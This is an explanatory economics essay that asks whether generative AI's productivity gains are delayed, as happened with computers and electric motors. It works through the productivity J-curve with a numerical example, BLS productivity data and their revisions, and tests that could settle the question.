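Much of the news coverage explained the executive survey by saying that the gains from AI are real but will come late. Rogelberg opened his Fortune story with the Solow paradox, and in July 高 wrote in Yicai that the paradox was recurring with AI. On this view, a finance director who saw no effect from AI in early 2026 is in the same position as one who had just bought computers in the 1980s.

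### Computers and electric motors

In 1987, Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By then, US productivity had been growing slowly for 14 years. The table gives average annual growth in output per hour in nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of US output. The figures up to 2008 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, and the rest from newer releases.

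| Period | Length | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 26 years | 2.8% |
| 1973–1979 | 6 years | 1.2% |
| 1979–1990 | 11 years | 1.4% |
| 1990–1995 | 5 years | 1.5% |
| 1995–2000 | 5 years | 2.5% |
| 2000–2005 | 5 years | 3.0% |
| 2005–2008 | 3 years | 1.7% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 12 years | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | Nearly 7 years | 2.2% |

The slowdown began before most offices had a computer, so computers did not cause it, but it was puzzling that heavy spending on them had not ended it. Growth recovered only after 1995, and people often credit investment in equipment and better technology for the recovery, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009). After ten years at the faster rate, output per hour was about 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 1.5%.

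The productivity boom from computers then faded, although the technology kept improving. In the Federal Reserve's *Change in Output per Hour, 1948-2007*, annual growth reaches 4.7% in 2003 and drops to 0.9% in 2006. Computers gave productivity a large but delayed boost, without permanently raising its growth rate.

Electricity is an older example. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly electric motors changed American factories. A steam engine drove every machine in a factory through rotating shafts and belts, so managers had to place the machines near the shafts, often on several floors. The first factories to switch replaced the engine with a large electric motor, kept the shafts and worked much as before. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work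 required, in cheaper single-storey buildings, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the others.

Owners had little reason to abandon an old building that still worked, so the change took decades. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and factory productivity surged in the next decade. An office that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same meetings and approvals is like the factory with one big motor.

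### How the productivity J-curve works

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a technology with uses across the whole economy pays off only after firms have redesigned their work, trained their staff and organised their data. Employees spend many hours on these changes, and the result is an asset because, like a new machine, it helps the firm produce more for years. But statisticians count a new machine as part of the economy's output and mostly leave out a redesigned process. They record the hours but not what the hours produced, so they understate productivity. Later, the uncounted asset helps the firm sell more, and statisticians overstate productivity growth.

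Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them do nothing but redesign the company's work around AI. In the third year they return to their usual jobs, and the new process lets everyone produce 10% more. In the table, the value of the redesign is what the ten employees would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Sales | Value of redesign work | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, including redesign |
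|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | $10 million | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 | $11 million | None | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Productivity never fell and later rose by 10%, but sales figures alone would show it falling by 10%, staying low for a year and then jumping by 22%. On a chart, the measured figures dip before they climb, roughly like the letter J.

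Measuring total factor productivity poses an additional problem, because part of the extra $1 million in sales is a return on the $2 million the company invested. If an asset of that size normally costs $400,000 a year in interest and wear, only about $600,000 is a gain beyond the resources used. Statisticians who don't know about the asset would count the full $1 million as a gain.

If the new process had turned out no better than the old one, sales would have returned to $10 million in the third year, and the first two years would have looked the same. A dip in productivity therefore doesn't show whether an investment was worthwhile.

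Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also estimated how much investment the statistics had missed in the computer age. Counting it would make US total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level, according to economist Alex Imas's review of AI research on the blog aleximas. That gap in the level built up over decades. If it took 40 years, the official figures understated growth by less than 0.4 percentage points a year.

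### Whether the rise has begun

On 15 February 2026, the day before NBER issued the executive survey, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. According to Imas's summary of the article, US statisticians had just cut their estimate of job growth by about 403,000, while the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and suggested that the US was moving from the J-curve's investment phase to its "harvest phase".

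Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures, came to agree with Brynjolfsson on 5 March. New data that day showed productivity growth of 2.8% over one year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. Imas had written that the gains from experiments were not yet appearing in national statistics, but that month he came to think the newest data were "showing signs of AI productivity gains", though he added that this was not the final word.

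Later data have weakened the case. The table shows how official estimates of annualized quarterly growth changed. The figures come from the March and August editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), except the newest, which come from the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
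| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| January–March 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | Not yet revised |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for March, the release Furman was reacting to, reported productivity growth of 2.8% for late 2025. By August the Bureau had revised that to 1.6%. A revision of 1.2 points in an annual rate changes the level of productivity by only about 0.3%, but executives thought AI had added about that much in three years.

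The economic growth that Brynjolfsson cited has not held up either. The August figures put growth in nonfarm business output at 1.3% for the last quarter of 2025. For the whole economy to have grown by 3.7%, the part outside nonfarm business, which is a quarter of the total, would have had to grow by about 11%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now reports productivity growth of 2.1% for all of 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024. Fourth-quarter comparisons support Brynjolfsson more, with growth of 2.5% in 2025 and 2.3% in 2024. His comparison also depends on the slow decade he chose as a baseline, because growth for all of 2025 matched the 2.1% average since 1947.

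Productivity grew by 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but single quarters vary widely, so this is weak evidence of a take-off. Over the year to that quarter, productivity grew by 2.1%, slightly below the 2.2% average since late 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three years into that period, so if AI were the main cause of the faster growth since late 2019, growth in the latest year should be clearly above the average.

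This agrees with the Federal Reserve Board economists' view that the pickup mostly predates generative AI. But Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, do not reject the idea of a delay. They expect AI to have "large and persistent productivity effects" because it is spreading widely, leading to related inventions and still improving quickly. Brynjolfsson also expects large gains, but they disagree with him about whether the gains are visible in the national figures yet.

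AI could also be raising productivity without visibly speeding up its growth. In the US survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of working hours saved with AI rose by 0.8 percentage points between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. If every saved hour had become extra output, this increase would have added about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If only half of the saved time had, it would have added about a quarter of a point, which revisions to the productivity data could easily hide. The estimate covers only time saved, not better products or the effects of building data centres.

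UK productivity is another reason for caution about crediting AI with the US pickup. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that UK output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. But it has risen by only 8.8% since 2019, or about 1.2% a year. UK firms in the executive survey used AI nearly as often as US firms, so something else probably explains much of the US lead. The UK figures also use a new method of counting working hours, which shows faster growth than the old one.

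Torsten Slok bases his pessimism on company accounts. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that Slok's data show flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at S&P 500 companies outside the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large technology firms that includes Microsoft and Nvidia. This is evidence against a large gain at the typical big company, but weaker evidence against any gain at all. Falling prices can hide a rise in what each worker produces, and without AI both revenue per worker and margins might have fallen. The data also don't show whether the gains are delayed, because revenue per worker would be flat now in that case too.

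### Hidden gains and future gains

People who say the gains are delayed may mean that AI has already made firms more productive in ways that statistics miss, or that it will once they reorganise. The J-curve covers both stages, but the evidence for each is different.

The executive survey offers little support for large hidden gains. If many firms were in the costly investment phase, many executives should have reported that AI had lowered sales per employee. Only 11% reported any effect, and the average effect was positive. Some executives may have missed a small fall or not connected it with AI, so the survey doesn't rule out hidden investment. But a fall like the one in the example would be hard to overlook.

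Hiding a gain also seems to require more work than most firms could be doing. If a firm's true productivity has risen by 2% but its sales per employee have not changed, about 2% of its labour must be going into work that nobody counts. The median firm in the survey of finance chiefs had 118 employees, so it would need more than two people working full time on the redesign. It spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025. Staff time may not appear in that budget, and large firms may be investing far more. Imas also cites research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues which suggests that the cost of integrating AI can mask gains. Even so, a hidden gain of 2% seems unlikely at the typical firm.

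The evidence is stronger that firms have not yet made the necessary changes. Executives told Peck that most companies had given workers AI tools without working out what to do next. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had achieved. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, said that companies worried about liability were stopping projects. His firm sells advice on transforming companies, so he has a commercial interest in saying they need it, but his account fits the waits for approval at Alibaba and the unchanged meetings in the Copilot trial.

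If these accounts are right, however, many firms have not reached the dip in the J-curve, because they have bought subscriptions but have not started the expensive work that is supposed to produce gains later. Their lack of gains now would then not be a sign that larger gains are coming. The start-up experiment is more encouraging, because founders who learned how others had reorganised their work around AI earned more within weeks, but it provides little evidence of how quickly a large company could do the same.

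### Whether the computer precedent applies

AI is spreading faster than computers or electric motors did, partly because it runs on equipment that offices already own, so firms don't have to wait for old factories to wear out before adopting it. If the need to replace equipment was the main reason the gains from those earlier technologies were delayed, AI's gains should arrive much sooner.

If earlier delays came mainly from the need to reorganise work, adopting AI quickly will shorten the delay less. A factory that ran on one large electric motor had adopted electricity but had not yet reorganised its work around it. Employees can start using a chatbot in a day, but someone still has to decide which approvals to drop, who is responsible for mistakes and what to do with the time saved. Nicholas Bloom, who co-wrote the executive survey, has said that people use AI more often outside work than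 at work, the reverse of the pattern with computers. Widespread use by individuals may therefore be a weaker sign of how far companies have changed than it was in the past.

Bloom also said that major technologies usually need more than ten years to affect the whole economy, and that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no visible effect in their first five years. These examples show that a long delay is possible, but not how likely it is that a technology with small early gains will have large ones later, because they include only technologies that succeeded. A fair test would also include technologies that people expected to transform the economy but never did.

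The history of computers does not provide a reliable timetable either. The delay in productivity gains was about 14 years counting from IBM's personal computer in 1981, but more than 40 counting from the first commercial machines in the early 1950s. Someone who expects delayed gains from AI could therefore still cite this precedent after another decade of disappointing results.

### What would count against a delay

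The small gains that executives report are consistent with a delay, but also with Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add only about 0.07% a year to total factor productivity. They therefore give little reason to prefer either view. The delay argument can be tested only if its supporters say when and where the gains should appear.

Bloom said that many people expect generative AI to break the historical pattern and pay off within five years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, that means by late 2027. If productivity growth is still about 2% a year by then, that forecast will have lost much of its support, though a ten-year delay would still be possible.

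Comparing firms is a better test than using national figures, which also reflect changes unrelated to AI. If the delay theory is right, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead first. If, after several years, they still produce no more per employee than similar firms that did not, a small effect is the better explanation. Existing studies are only suggestive. The Irish study found that gains were slow to appear, as the theory predicts, but they were also short-lived, which the theory does not predict.

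An older American study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2023), described by Imas, suggests that some gains from AI may never appear in productivity figures. Over eight years, a typical difference in AI staffing between firms was associated with about 20% higher sales and 18% higher employment, but the researchers found no link with sales per worker or total factor productivity. The firms had used AI to develop more products, and needed more people to make and sell them. The data end in 2018, before generative AI, so the study can't show what effect chatbots will have.

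Executives' forecasts of larger gains over the next three years add little independent support for a delayed gain. These executives had seen the same product demonstrations and read the same predictions as everyone else. If they based their forecasts on those predictions, treating the forecasts as further evidence would count the same opinion twice. Similar caution applies to what companies tell investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though its effects are not clear in national data.

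The forecast gains from AI are also smaller than those of the computer boom. US executives, the most optimistic in the four countries, expected AI to add about 0.7% a year to sales per employee. After 1995, annual US productivity growth rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Even if the executives are right, and none of their gains come at the expense of other firms, AI would not match the computer boom by the end of 2028.

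The researchers can check these forecasts by asking executives again, in the winter of 2028–29, what AI has done over the previous three years. An average near the predicted 1.4% would support the view that the gains were delayed, although it would still rest on the executives' own judgement of what AI had caused. Another average close to 0.3% would mean that the gains had not come when the executives expected them.
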